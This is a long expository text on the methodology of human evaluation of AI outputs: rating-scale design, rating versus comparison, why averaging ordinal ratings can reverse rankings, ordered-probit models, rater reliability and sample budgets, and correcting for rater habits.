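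Some testers describe each point on the scale for raters. *SpeechSplice* defines a 4 as slightly unnatural but high-quality speech, a 3 as somewhat unnatural but understandable, and a 2 as noticeably unnatural and difficult to listen to. Each description combines several properties, so the scale fits only outputs in which those properties improve and worsen together. A completely natural voice in a poor recording doesn't match any of the five descriptions, and the listener has to ignore part of one to give a rating. *TTSDS2* describes only the two ends of its scale, so listeners have to decide for themselves what a 3 means. Detailed descriptions give raters less freedom, but a description that fits badly can be worse than none. *SpeechSplice* prints its instructions, descriptions and button labels in full, so readers can at least see the problem.

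Raters probably need the most guidance on the middle of the scale. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems in which people repeated their very high and very low ratings more consistently than those in between. They also warn against guidelines that try to answer every possible question, because raters can't remember long instructions and work more slowly with them.

### Rating one output or comparing several

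Testers can ask raters to give an output a number, say whether it meets a criterion, choose the better of two outputs, or pick the best and worst in a set. The choice of question can change the result even if every rater's opinion stays the same.

Suppose five people rate two answers, X and Y, on a five-point scale. All five give X a 3, while three give Y a 5 and two give it a 2. Y wins with a mean of 3.8 to X's 3.0. If the testers instead ask only whether each answer is acceptable, and each person says yes to anything they would rate 3 or higher, X wins with five yeses to Y's three. The yes-or-no question doesn't record how much the three people who gave Y a 5 liked it.

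In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared four such methods on the same chatbot answers. They gave four language models a short text from their organisation's intranet and asked them why listening tests are conducted. The models came from a March 2024 leaderboard and are now old, but their age matters little when comparing rating methods. The researchers chose one good and one bad answer from the 20 that each model produced, making eight texts in all.

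Twenty people took part, five for each method. One group rated every text from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. Another answered yes, no or "I don't know" for each criterion. A third compared all 28 possible pairs of texts, and the fourth picked the best and worst from sets of four. The first column of the table gives each model's mean rating, and the other columns give the total for its two texts.

| Place | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Yes or no | Pairs | Best and worst |
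|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 (3.94) | GPT-4 (77) | GPT-4 (333) | GPT-4 (44) |
| 2 | Llama (2.89) | Llama (53) | Luminous (249) | Mistral (−6) |
| 3 | Luminous (2.81) | Luminous (51) | Llama (226) | Llama (−15) |
| 4 | Mistral (2.72) | Mistral (46) | Mistral (215) | Luminous (−23) |

GPT-4 came first under every method, but the order of the other models changed. Popp and colleagues write that Mistral was always last, although it ranks second in their own best-and-worst totals. The correlations they report between the methods fit the totals rather than that claim.

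The study is weak evidence that the method caused these changes. Each method had its own five raters, so the raters changed whenever the method did. The lower three models were only 0.17 points apart on the five-point scale, and five different raters using the same scale could easily have reordered them. The researchers say that the groups were too small for meaningful comparisons between the models.

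They did find clear practical differences. Comparing pairs took an average of 61 minutes, against 26 for the ratings. Three of the five people who compared pairs found the work tedious or exhausting, and some participants began to skim. Two of the five who answered yes or no wanted something in between, such as "partly true". However, Elangovan and colleagues cite work in which people were more consistent when they chose between two outputs than when they rated them. People who choose also don't have to decide what a 3 means, but their choice shows only which output they prefer, and both could be terrible.

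### One overall rating or several

The ten criteria in the study by Popp and colleagues belonged to two groups, honesty and comprehensibility. Among the five people who rated from 1 to 5, Luminous received the lowest mean for honesty, 2.44, but the second-highest for comprehensibility, 3.18. Llama and Mistral both scored higher than Luminous on honesty and lower on comprehensibility. The same five people rated the same texts on both groups of criteria, so a difference in raters can't explain the change in ranking, although five raters are very few.

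The researchers chose to give the two groups equal weight in the overall mean of 2.81 for Luminous. Someone who needs accurate answers might use only the 2.44. If testers ask for a single overall rating instead, each rater does this weighting privately, and nobody can undo it afterwards.

Separate ratings are useful only if raters can tell the criteria apart. Participants complained that readability and fluency overlapped, as did comprehensibility and understandability. In the interviews, 45% said they had trouble deciding whether a text was honest, partly because they would have needed to know the intent of the author, which was a language model.

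One definition was wrong for the task because it described relevance as how relevant the *source text* was to the user's question. The source text and the question were the same for all eight answers, so a rater who followed the definition literally would have given every answer the same rating. The actual means ranged from 1.0 to 4.4, so raters evidently judged the relevance of the answers instead. A reader who relied on the published definition would misunderstand the score.

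The raters may not have read the definition. Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues report in *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts* that people in the same sessions often ignored the definitions or couldn't find them. A definition appeared only when someone held the pointer over a small icon for a moment, and clicking the icon sent them to the top of the page.

The researchers then redesigned the form used for the 1-to-5 ratings and gave it to five new people with the same texts. The original form had different labels for each criterion, while the new one used a single agreement scale with words at all five points and made the definitions and texts easier to see. Each group gave 400 ratings, covering eight texts and ten criteria. The first group chose the middle answer 59 times and the second 33 times. The new labels may have helped people commit themselves,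 but the drop may also be due to the clearer definitions, the new layout or the change of raters.

### What a report should contain

ITU, the telephone standards agency, sets out rules for reporting these scores in *Mean opinion score interpretation and reporting* (ITU, 2016), which is still in force. It covers the common types of mean opinion score and the minimum information readers need to interpret one correctly. According to the standard, comparing scores from separate experiments isn't meaningful unless the experiments were designed for that purpose, and even then the comparison needs a statistical check.

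ITU's companion standard on terminology also provides labels for audio bandwidth, interface type and video resolution. These labels would stop someone from comparing a narrowband telephone call with a high-fidelity recording as if the conditions were equal, but they wouldn't distinguish two listening tests that used the same equipment and defined naturalness differently.

In *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), the ITU asks that every report describe the test configurations, the material, the observers and the methods as fully as possible. For ratings of AI outputs, a full description of the method would have to include the exact question, the scale's labels and allowed steps, and any instructions about what to ignore.

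Two averaged scores are on the same scale only if the raters answered the same question and chose from the same set of answers. If the questions differ, a gap between the scores could come entirely from the wording, even if both scales run from 1 to 5. Scores from the same question may still not be comparable, because the panels of raters and the other outputs in the tests may differ.

### When the ranking survives

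A researcher could reply that the absolute number rarely matters. Most tests exist to find out which system is better, and a change of wording that raises every score leaves the order alone. This is often right, and the condition for it is easy to state. Suppose system A leads system B by $D$ points under one wording, and a new wording raises their scores by $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$. The new lead is

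$$D + \delta_A - \delta_B ,$$

so B overtakes A only if it gains more than $D$ points *relative to A*. Large leads are therefore safer than small ones.

In the study by Popp and colleagues, the same three of the eight texts came last under all four methods. One consisted of the letters A to E, another repeated a single clause until it ran out of space, and the third was a jumble of scoring notes and unrelated questions. On the five-point scale, the best of these averaged 1.60 and the worst of the other five averaged 3.90, a gap too large for any reasonable change to the question to close.

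The five readable texts all scored between 3.90 and 4.22, and their order was less stable across methods. Luminous's best text came first under three of the methods, and Llama's best came first when people answered yes or no. GPT-4 never had the top text, but it ranked first overall because both its texts were readable, while each of the other models had one of the three broken texts, which lowered its total. GPT-4 stayed first under every method because its lead depended on the large gap between readable and broken texts.

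Comparisons between good modern systems often look more like the five readable texts. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) warns that the basic listening test for isolated sentences has become saturated, and that researchers must design it carefully to find meaningful differences. A change in the question's wording can also reverse a small lead. Suppose one system scores 2.3 for naturalness and 2.9 for quality, while a competitor scores 2.5 for both. The competitor wins if the testers ask about naturalness and loses if they ask about quality.

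## What the arithmetic mean assumes about ratings

A small lead can also disappear when the rating categories are numbered differently, even if the question, the raters and all their answers stay the same. Analysts usually number the categories 1 to 5, but other numbers in the same order describe the raters' choices equally well and can produce a different winner.

### Order and distance

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. After seven years its members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. They had argued over the sone scale of loudness, which the psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped create. His reply to them, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), sorted scales into four types according to what their numbers represent.

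On a nominal scale, numbers are only labels, like the numbers on football shirts. An ordinal scale also puts things in order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means a harder mineral but doesn't show how much harder. An interval scale has equal steps, so the difference between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius is the same as the difference between 20 and 30. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so one object can be twice as long as another.

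Stevens classified scales by which renumberings preserve their information. An ordinal scale can be renumbered in any way that keeps the order. An interval scale can be renumbered only by $x' = ax + b$ with $a$ positive, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A statistic suits a scale if it still identifies the same thing after every renumbering the scale allows. The median suits an ordinal scale because the middle rating stays in the middle, but the mean needs an interval scale.

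Ratings in words appear to be ordinal. A rater who calls one answer "good" and another "fair" has ranked them without saying how far apart they are. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that most scoring guides for AI agents use ordinal scales, such as 1 to 5 for helpfulness. It also warns against ignoring the order. Fleiss' kappa, a common measure of agreement between raters, treats a disagreement between 1 and 5 as no worse than one between 4 and 5.

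### New numbers for the same ratings

In the running example, five novices give explanation A a 5 and five experts give it a 2, while all ten give B a 3. Suppose an analyst keeps the order of the five categories but assigns them the values 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5.

| Value of each category | Mean of A | Mean of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 1, 2, 4, 4.5, 5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

B now wins, although no rater has changed an answer. To see when this can happen, let $v_1 < v_2 < \dots < v_5$ be the values of the categories, and let $S_k$ be the share of raters who chose category $k$ or higher. The mean is

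$$M = v_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{5} (v_k - v_{k-1})\,S_k ,$$

so each step on the scale acts as a weight. All ten raters put both explanations at 2 or higher. At 3 or higher, B leads by 100% to 50%. At 4 or higher and again at 5, A leads by 50% to nothing. A therefore wins if the two steps from 3 to 5 are together worth more than the single step from 2 to 3, and B wins if they are worth less.

With equal steps, A's advantage is two to one, so the steps would have to be very unequal to reverse the result. Whether that is plausible depends on what the categories mean to the raters. If a 2 means "contains a serious mistake" and outputs rated 3 or higher are all correct and differ only in polish, the step from 2 to 3 could easily be the biggest on the scale. Such unequal steps are less plausible on a scale for background hiss.

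If one output has at least as large a share of ratings as the other at or above every category, its mean can't be lower under any renumbering that keeps the categories in order, because all the weights are positive. A and B don't meet this condition, since each has a larger share than the other at or above some category.

Researchers sometimes space rating values unequally on purpose. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) grades the statements in an AI answer with five verdicts. "Fully" supported counts as 1.0, "partially" as 0.7 and "none" as 0. A drop from 0.7 to 0.3 signals serious problems, and this gap of 0.4 is larger than the 0.25 that would separate five equally spaced verdicts.

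In *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), nine experts looked at automated scores from 0 to 10 and chose one of five phrases to show how far they agreed. "About right" left the score unchanged, and each of the other phrases changed it by a set amount. The researchers treated the result as the expert's own score and compared it with the automated one. The average error therefore depends partly on the amounts the researchers assigned to the phrases.

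### One rater's 4 and another's

A mean also assumes that a one-point difference means the same thing for every rater. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) point out in *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* that researchers usually don't know whether the distances between categories are the same for every participant.

Some differences between raters do little harm. If the experts rate everything one point too low, correcting their ratings raises the averages for A and B equally and leaves the gap at 0.5, because every expert rated both explanations. If strict raters get one system's outputs and lenient raters get another's, the gap between the systems' averages is wrong, though a model that estimates each rater's severity can help.

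The problem is more serious if some raters spread their ratings out and others keep them close together. The novices prefer A by two points and the experts prefer B by one, so the mean counts each novice's preference as twice as strong as an expert's. That may be correct, but the experts may also save the ends of the scale for extraordinary work, so that one of their points reflects as strong a preference as three of a novice's. In that case, B should rank ahead of A.

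The same assumption explains how a mean and a majority vote can disagree. If 40% of the population are novices, A averages 3.2 and B averages 3.0, even though 60% of the raters score B higher. The mean and the vote disagree whenever novices make up more than a third but less than half of the population.

The vote depends only on which of the two explanations each person prefers, so it doesn't matter how anyone uses the scale. It also ignores how strong a preference is, so someone who barely prefers B counts as much as someone who finds it useless. The mean lets a minority with strong preferences outweigh a majority with weak ones, which is reasonable only if the ratings reflect how strong each person's preference is.

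### Modelling the categories

Statisticians can avoid choosing a value for each category by modelling how raters pick one. The ordered-probit model does this in three steps.

A latent-variable model of ratings assumes that each rater has an impression of the output that can fall anywhere on a continuous line. The impression is called latent because nobody observes it. The model also assumes that different raters' impressions of the same output follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, where $\mu$ represents the output's latent quality.

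Four thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2 < \tau_3 < \tau_4$ divide the line into five stretches, one for each category. The thresholds needn't be evenly spaced. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, suggest that people might move easily from a 3 to a 4 but keep the 5 for something exceptional, which would put the last threshold far to the right.

Finally, each rater reports the category in which the impression falls. The probability of category $k$ is the area under the bell curve between its two thresholds:

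$$P(\text{rating} = k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_k - \mu}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{k-1} - \mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and the outermost thresholds are minus and plus infinity. In an example from Bürkner and Vuorre, a category lies between thresholds at −1 and 1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. About 84% of the curve lies below 1 and 16% below −1, so 68% of people choose that category.

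In practice the analyst estimates the thresholds from the ratings. Syiem and Velloso give a simple version. If 10% of the ratings are 1s, the first threshold is at −1.28, because a tenth of a standard bell curve lies below that point. If another 15% are 2s, the next threshold is at −0.67, because a quarter of the curve lies below it. Statistical software estimates the thresholds and the outputs' means together. The zero and the unit of the line are arbitrary, so the analyst has to set them.

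The model estimates the steps between ratings instead of assuming they are equal, but it normally uses the same thresholds for every rater. It therefore still assumes that a 4 means the same thing from every rater, unless the analyst adds terms for individual raters.

### False, missed and reversed differences

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, used the ordered-probit approach to show that researchers who treat ordinal ratings as ordinary numbers can find a difference that doesn't exist (a false alarm) or overlook a real one (a miss). They can also get means in the opposite order to the latent means (a reversal).

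Four invented systems show how all three can happen. The thresholds are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, so the steps are equal. The last column gives the average score a very large panel would produce.

| System | Latent mean | Latent standard deviation | Averaged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| L | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.48 |
| M | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.97 |
| N | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.83 |

L and M have the same latent mean, so the half-point difference between their average ratings is false. M's latent mean is half a point better than K's, but their average ratings are almost equal, so averaging hides the difference. N's latent mean is also half a point better than K's, but its average rating is lower.

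All of this happens because the scale stops at 5. Half of N's raters give it a 5, and many of them would go higher if they could. Some of the 12% who give it a 1 would go lower, but there are fewer of them. So the more raters differ about a good system, the more its average falls. Bürkner and Vuorre list three causes of the errors: unequal spreads like these, unequal distances between categories, and ratings that pile up at the ends instead of forming a bell shape.

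Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the scores in the table already come from an unlimited panel. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several ordinal questions doesn't solve the problem either. They also found that an analyst who has only treated the ratings as numbers can't reliably detect it.

Researchers often treat ordinal ratings as ordinary numbers. Liddell and Kruschke looked at articles in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", the name for this kind of rating scale, and every article that analysed ordinal data treated them this way. Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers from the 2024 volume of a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and 319 of the 527 tests they classified made the same assumption. Only ten analyses used models from the family that includes the ordered probit. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports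 that AI leaderboards also routinely treat ratings as ordinary numbers. It says that this "produces systematic inversions", which is a stronger claim than Liddell and Kruschke's work supports, because they showed that reversals can happen but not that most rankings contain them.

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, studied how often evaluations of machine-written text miss real differences. They fitted ordered-probit models to ratings from earlier studies and used the results to simulate new experiments, 100 for each design. An ordinal analysis with 50 texts detected real differences about as often as a conventional analysis with 100 texts. Since the simulated ratings came from an ordered-probit model, it isn't surprising that the ordinal analysis did better. The reduction in texts needed could be smaller if real raters don't behave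 as the model assumes.

The bell curve is also an assumption, and it matters most at the ends of the scale. N's latent mean depends on how far above the top threshold its admirers would have rated it, which the model infers from the shape of the curve. The assumption causes more trouble in the running example, where A has 2s and 5s but no 3s or 4s, a pattern that no single bell curve with ordinary thresholds produces. B has only 3s, so the model cannot estimate its spread from its ratings. An analyst could give novices and experts separate curves, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each group.

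### The case for averaging anyway

Stevens thought that, "in the strictest propriety", means should not be used with ordinal data, but he allowed them "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because they often led to useful results. He added that they are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

*On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953) makes a more radical objection through a story. A professor sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine, and the first-year students complain that theirs are too low. A statistician averages the numbers and finds that they are very unlikely to be so low by chance. The professor protests that shirt numbers are only names. The statistician tells him to draw more samples from the machine, and almost none has a mean as low as the first-years'. The professor concludes that someone tampered with the machine. Although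 the numbers serve only as names, averaging them has apparently helped answer a sensible question, whether the first-years' low numbers were due to chance.

Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord’s statistical treatment of football numbers*, reply that the question was about the machine, not the players. The numbers only identify the players, but their mean measures how far the machine is biased towards low numbers. The two authors argue that this bias has an interval scale, so on their account the story fits Stevens's rule.

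If a large enough panel gave ratings in the same proportions, Lord's statistician could use a test to show that chance doesn't explain the gap between A's 3.5 and B's 3.0. That would mean raters respond differently to the two explanations, regardless of how much quality each category represents. But the test can't show that A is better, because B would be significantly ahead after the renumbering.

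Others have defended means by arguing that they usually work. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, describe 1966 simulations by Baker, Hardyck and Petrinovich, which suggested that whether a scale is ordinal or interval makes little difference for typical data. Part of the argument relied on the central limit theorem, by which the mean of a large sample follows a bell curve even if the individual ratings don't. This makes the usual tests more trustworthy as tests of the mean, but it can't show that the steps between ratings are equal. Velleman and Wilkinson call the arguments "somewhat ad hoc".

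Means are likely to be robust when one system gets better ratings across the whole scale, because moderate changes to the distances between rating points then can't reverse the order. They are much less robust when one system gets more 5s but also more 2s, as with A and B. A test on typical data gives little reassurance about such a case.

Velleman and Wilkinson also quote Guttman, who wrote in 1977 that "permission is not required in data analysis". He thought researchers should instead state their loss function, meaning how bad each kind of error is for their purpose. The mean minimizes the total squared distance from the ratings, while the median minimizes the total unsquared distance. Guttman's advice suits A and B because following it requires someone to say how much a move from 2 to 3 is worth.

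An averaged score can be read as an index without assuming that the ratings measure a hidden quality in equal steps. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which draws on ratings of streets and public spaces, treats ratings as roughly interval and justifies this as "a pragmatic convention", but calls for cautious interpretation and checks against other evidence. If the index uses the values 1 to 5, A's 3.5 and B's 3.0 are correct, and the renumbered scores are also correct under a different convention.

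The convention still includes a trade-off. With equal steps, one rater who moves from 3 to 5 offsets two who drop from 3 to 2. With the other values, it takes two such rises to offset one such drop. This doesn't matter to people who only want to record scores consistently, but anyone who uses the scores to choose an explanation has accepted one of these trade-offs and should be able to defend it.

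### Other ways to summarise the ratings

The alternatives to the mean make different assumptions. The second column of the table uses the population with 40% novices.

| Summary | Which explanation wins | What it assumes | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | A, 3.2 to 3.0 | Equal steps, and points worth the same from every rater | How ratings spread around the mean |
| Median | B, 3 to 2 | Raters use the categories alike | How far other ratings lie from the middle |
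| Share at 4 or higher | A, 40% to 0% | Raters agree on where 4 begins, and that line matters | Differences on either side of the line |
| Share at 3 or higher | B, 100% to 40% | The same for the line at 3 | The same |
| Majority vote | B, 60% to 40% | Each rater can put the two in order | Strength of preference |
| Latent mean | Depends on the model | A bell curve and shared thresholds | The familiar 1-to-5 units |

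The median falls on the same rating however the ratings are renumbered, as long as their order is kept, but it is coarse. Several good systems could all have a median of 4 even if one of them got far more 5s. The median can also be undefined, as with the original ten raters, whose middle two ratings for A are a 2 and a 5. Analysts usually take the midpoint, 3.5, but that again assumes equal steps, and Stevens objected to this kind of interpolation too. Other quantiles can help show how raters disagree.

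The share of ratings above a threshold is easy to understand and doesn't change when the rating categories are renumbered in the same order, but the choice of threshold can decide the winner. Testers have a good reason to use a threshold when it marks a practical difference, such as whether an answer is safe to publish. If they choose it after seeing the ratings, they can often pick one that gives the result they want.

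Researchers can also calculate several summaries and check whether they lead to the same conclusions. *RbtAct* (2026), a study of AI-written feedback for peer review, reported medians, the share of ratings at 4 or higher and ridit scores alongside its means. A ridit score shows where a system's ratings stand in the pooled ratings of all systems, with 0.5 as the average. The study's main conclusions were the same under each summary, which is good evidence that they didn't depend on assuming equal steps between ratings.

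*RbtAct* also ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test and described its analysis as avoiding the assumption of equal intervals. The medians, shares and ridits do avoid it, but the signed-rank test does not, because, as Syiem and Velloso explain, it subtracts one rating from another before ranking the differences. In the running example, the test ranks the novices' two-point preferences above the experts' one-point preferences and favours A, with rank totals of 40 and 15. After the renumbering, the novices' gap is one point and the experts' is two, so the test favours B by 40 to 15. Counting how many raters prefer each explanation gives five for A and five for B under any numbering that keeps the categories in order.

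## How many raters are needed and how to correct for their habits

Ten other raters might not have split five to five, because any summary of ratings depends on who happened to be on the panel. Testers can either recruit more raters, so that individual habits average out, or estimate each rater's habits and correct the ratings for them.

### Where the variation comes from

The model behind the "true quality" reading of the mean treats a rating as a general average plus a value for the output, a habit of the rater and a remainder. If these parts vary independently, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

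$$\operatorname{Var}(r_{ij}) = \sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 .$$

Here $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance between outputs, $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance in severity (a rater's tendency to give lower ratings than others to the same outputs), and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the remaining variance.

This remainder includes raters' own views of particular outputs as well as error. In the running example, the novices average 4.0 over the two explanations and the experts average 2.5, so the experts are more severe by 1.5 points. Severity alone would put the groups 1.5 points apart on both explanations, but they are three points apart on A and agree on B. The model puts that mismatch in the remainder, although nobody in the example made a mistake.

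Testers can separate a rater's occasional mistakes from their opinions only if the rater judges the same output more than once. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of tests judged by language models, had each judge score everything three times for this reason. People are harder to test this way because they may remember their first answer and so appear more consistent than they are.

Specialists in educational testing call this approach generalizability theory. It divides the error among sources such as raters, test items and occasions, so testers can see which to sample more heavily. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) contrasts it with classical test theory, which has a single error term.

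### The reliability of a mean

Suppose the variances are 0.5 between outputs, 0.2 in severity and 0.8 for the remainder, and that $k$ different people rate each output. Averaging divides the last two variances by $k$ but leaves the differences between outputs alone. The reliability of the mean is the share of its variance that comes from the outputs:

$$R_k = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + (\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)/k} .$$

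For one rater this is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. If the same $k$ people rate every output, a harsh rater lowers all the scores equally, so $\sigma_b^2$ doesn't affect comparisons between outputs.

| Raters per output | Reliability, separate raters for each output | Reliability for comparisons, one shared panel | Standard error of an output's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
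| 10 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

The last column gives the typical distance between the panel's mean and the mean of the whole population the raters came from. Halving that distance takes four times as many raters.

A shared panel helps only with comparisons. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes relative reliability from absolute reliability, which counts every source of error. A regulator who checks a score against a fixed pass mark needs absolute reliability, because an unusually harsh panel could fail a good product. Five raters have an absolute reliability of 0.71, whether they are shared or separate.

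Reliability approaches 1 as $k$ grows, however much individual raters differ, so a reliable mean is not evidence that raters agree. Suppose the variance between outputs is only 0.05 and the other two variances add up to 2.0. The correlation between two people's ratings is then about 0.02, so one person's rating barely predicts another's. Yet the mean of 1,000 raters has a reliability of 0.96. If 10,000 raters were drawn from a population of half novices and half experts, they would give explanation A a mean of 3.5 with a standard error of 0.015. A second such panel would produce almost the same mean, and its members would disagree about A as much as the first panel did. Testers who want to report agreement should therefore give the reliability of a single rater.

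The number of raters needed also depends on how much the outputs differ in quality, so no fixed number is enough for every test. If the systems in a test are close in quality and the variance between outputs falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the mean of ten separate raters has a reliability of only 0.33, even though the raters are as careful as before.

### More outputs or more raters per output

A tester with money for 1,000 ratings can have 1,000 outputs rated once or 100 outputs rated ten times. For the averaged score of a whole system, the variance formula gives a clear answer. If $N$ outputs each have $K$ raters of their own, the variance of the system's mean is

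$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{NK} .$$

The budget fixes the total number of ratings, $NK$, and therefore the second term. The standard error then depends only on $N$, and rating more outputs always lowers it. With the variances above, rating 1,000 outputs once each gives a standard error of 0.04, while rating 100 outputs ten times each gives 0.08. But with one rating per output, each output's score comes from one person and has a reliability of only 0.33, so this design is a poor way to find out which outputs were good.

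This assumes a new rater for every rating. In practice the same people rate many outputs, and adding more outputs doesn't average out their habits. *CodecMOS-Accent* collected 19,600 sets of ratings from 25 listeners. If the variance in severity between listeners were 0.2, that alone would give the overall average rating a standard error of 0.09, however many clips they rated. Having the same panel rate every system removes this problem from comparisons between systems, unless some raters particularly like or dislike one system's style. *Ask Which, Not How Good* includes a term for such preferences in its model of machine judges and points out that their effect shrinks only with more judges, not with more test items.

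*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) used simulation to look for the smallest labeling budget with which a significance test could detect that one AI model is better than another. The researchers started with five sets of human labels, such as whether a social media comment is toxic, and fitted a probability model to each set so that a computer could generate any number of labels per item. The computer then generated human reference labels and the answers of two imaginary AI models. Model A was better by design, because its answers came from the same distribution as the human labels, while model B's came from that distribution mixed with noise.

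The experiments used budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels, with 1 to 500 labels per item, and several statistics. Accuracy measures how often the model's most common label for an item matches the people's. Total variation compares the share of each label, so it distinguishes a 60–40 split from a 90–10 split even when the majority label is the same. The table shows the smallest successful budget and the best number of labels per item when model B had 30% noise.

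| Labels | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive texts, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, third question | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

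The number of labels needed per item depends on the statistic. A majority vote can be right even when many of its labels are noisy, so extra labels per item help the worse model catch up on accuracy. Total variation needs many labels because one or two can't show how raters' opinions are divided. The number also depends on the purpose of the analysis. At the same budgets, Pandita and colleagues got the narrowest confidence intervals for total variation with one to eight labels per item.

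In *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), two of the researchers recommend more than ten raters per item in many cases, and about 1,000 labels in total, for tests that compare the range of human opinion. They call the usual one to five raters "often insufficient". For accuracy, they recommend adding items instead, which fits four of the five rows in the table.

The very high numbers of labels per item should be treated with caution. At 120 labels per item, a budget of 1,000 labels covers only eight items. That works in the simulation because the same procedure makes model B worse on every item, but a real model might fail on one kind of question that isn't among the eight. Pandita and colleagues didn't try other kinds of noise, and they couldn't afford to check their predictions by collecting new labels.

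Numerical ratings may need much larger budgets. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) studied them with a similar simulator in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* One of their statistics was a model's average distance from each item's mean human rating. Pandita and Homan (2026) report in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* that even with 1,000 items, this statistic needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in all, to detect a difference. The two simulators make model B worse in different ways, so the kind of rating doesn't fully explain the gap between 1,000 and 25,000 ratings.

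Both studies treated every rating as if it came from a new person. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), resampled real raters instead. In the toxicity data, raters had labelled comments in batches of 20. When the simulation kept these batches together, the smallest number of labels that was enough for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Ignoring who gave which label had made the results look more certain than they were. Testers can avoid this mistake only if the dataset identifies the raters, which public datasets often don't do.

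All three studies measure how well a model reproduces human judgements, not how highly people rate its outputs, so their recommended numbers don't transfer directly to averaged quality scores. Their general lesson, that testers need to choose the statistic before they divide the budget, still applies. Estimating a system's overall mean requires many outputs and many different people, while scoring individual outputs or showing how opinion divides requires many raters per output.

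### More raters from the wrong population

A larger panel brings the mean closer to that of the population it came from, which may not be the target population. If $P$ is the target and the testers recruit from $P'$ instead, the expected squared error of the panel's mean is

$$\left(Q_{P'} - Q_P\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k} ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of ratings of that output within $P'$. Only the second term shrinks as $k$ grows.

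Suppose testers want explanation A's average score in the town where 20% of people are novices, but they recruit raters in the town where 80% are. The score is 2.6 in the first town and 4.4 in the second. Recruiting 1,000 raters instead of ten reduces the standard error from 0.38 to 0.04, but the 95% interval then runs from about 4.3 to 4.5, which excludes 2.6. Ten raters from the first town would usually give an average much closer to 2.6.

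Real panels can go wrong in this way because disagreement is often related to raters' backgrounds and beliefs. Pandita and Homan cite research that links it to race, gender, age, education, first language, and religious and political beliefs. If testers know the make-up of the target population, they can weight each group's ratings by its share of that population, but weighting can't account for a group with no raters on the panel.

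### Standardising each rater's scores

The simplest correction uses each rater's own ratings as the yardstick. If $\bar r_j$ is the mean of rater $j$'s ratings and $s_j$ is their standard deviation, the standardised rating is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{r_{ij} - \bar r_j}{s_j} .$$

Subtracting each rater's mean from their ratings removes severity. Dividing by the rater's standard deviation spreads out the ratings of people who stay near the middle of the scale, a habit called centrality.

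In the running example, subtracting each person's mean turns the novices' ratings into +1 for A and −1 for B, and the experts' into −0.5 and +0.5. A still leads by half a point. Dividing by the standard deviations, 1 for the novices and 0.5 for the experts, gives +1 and −1 for the novices and −1 and +1 for the experts, so the two explanations tie. With only two outputs, standardising makes everyone's preference the same size, so the mean reflects only how many people prefer each output and loses any real difference in how strongly they feel.

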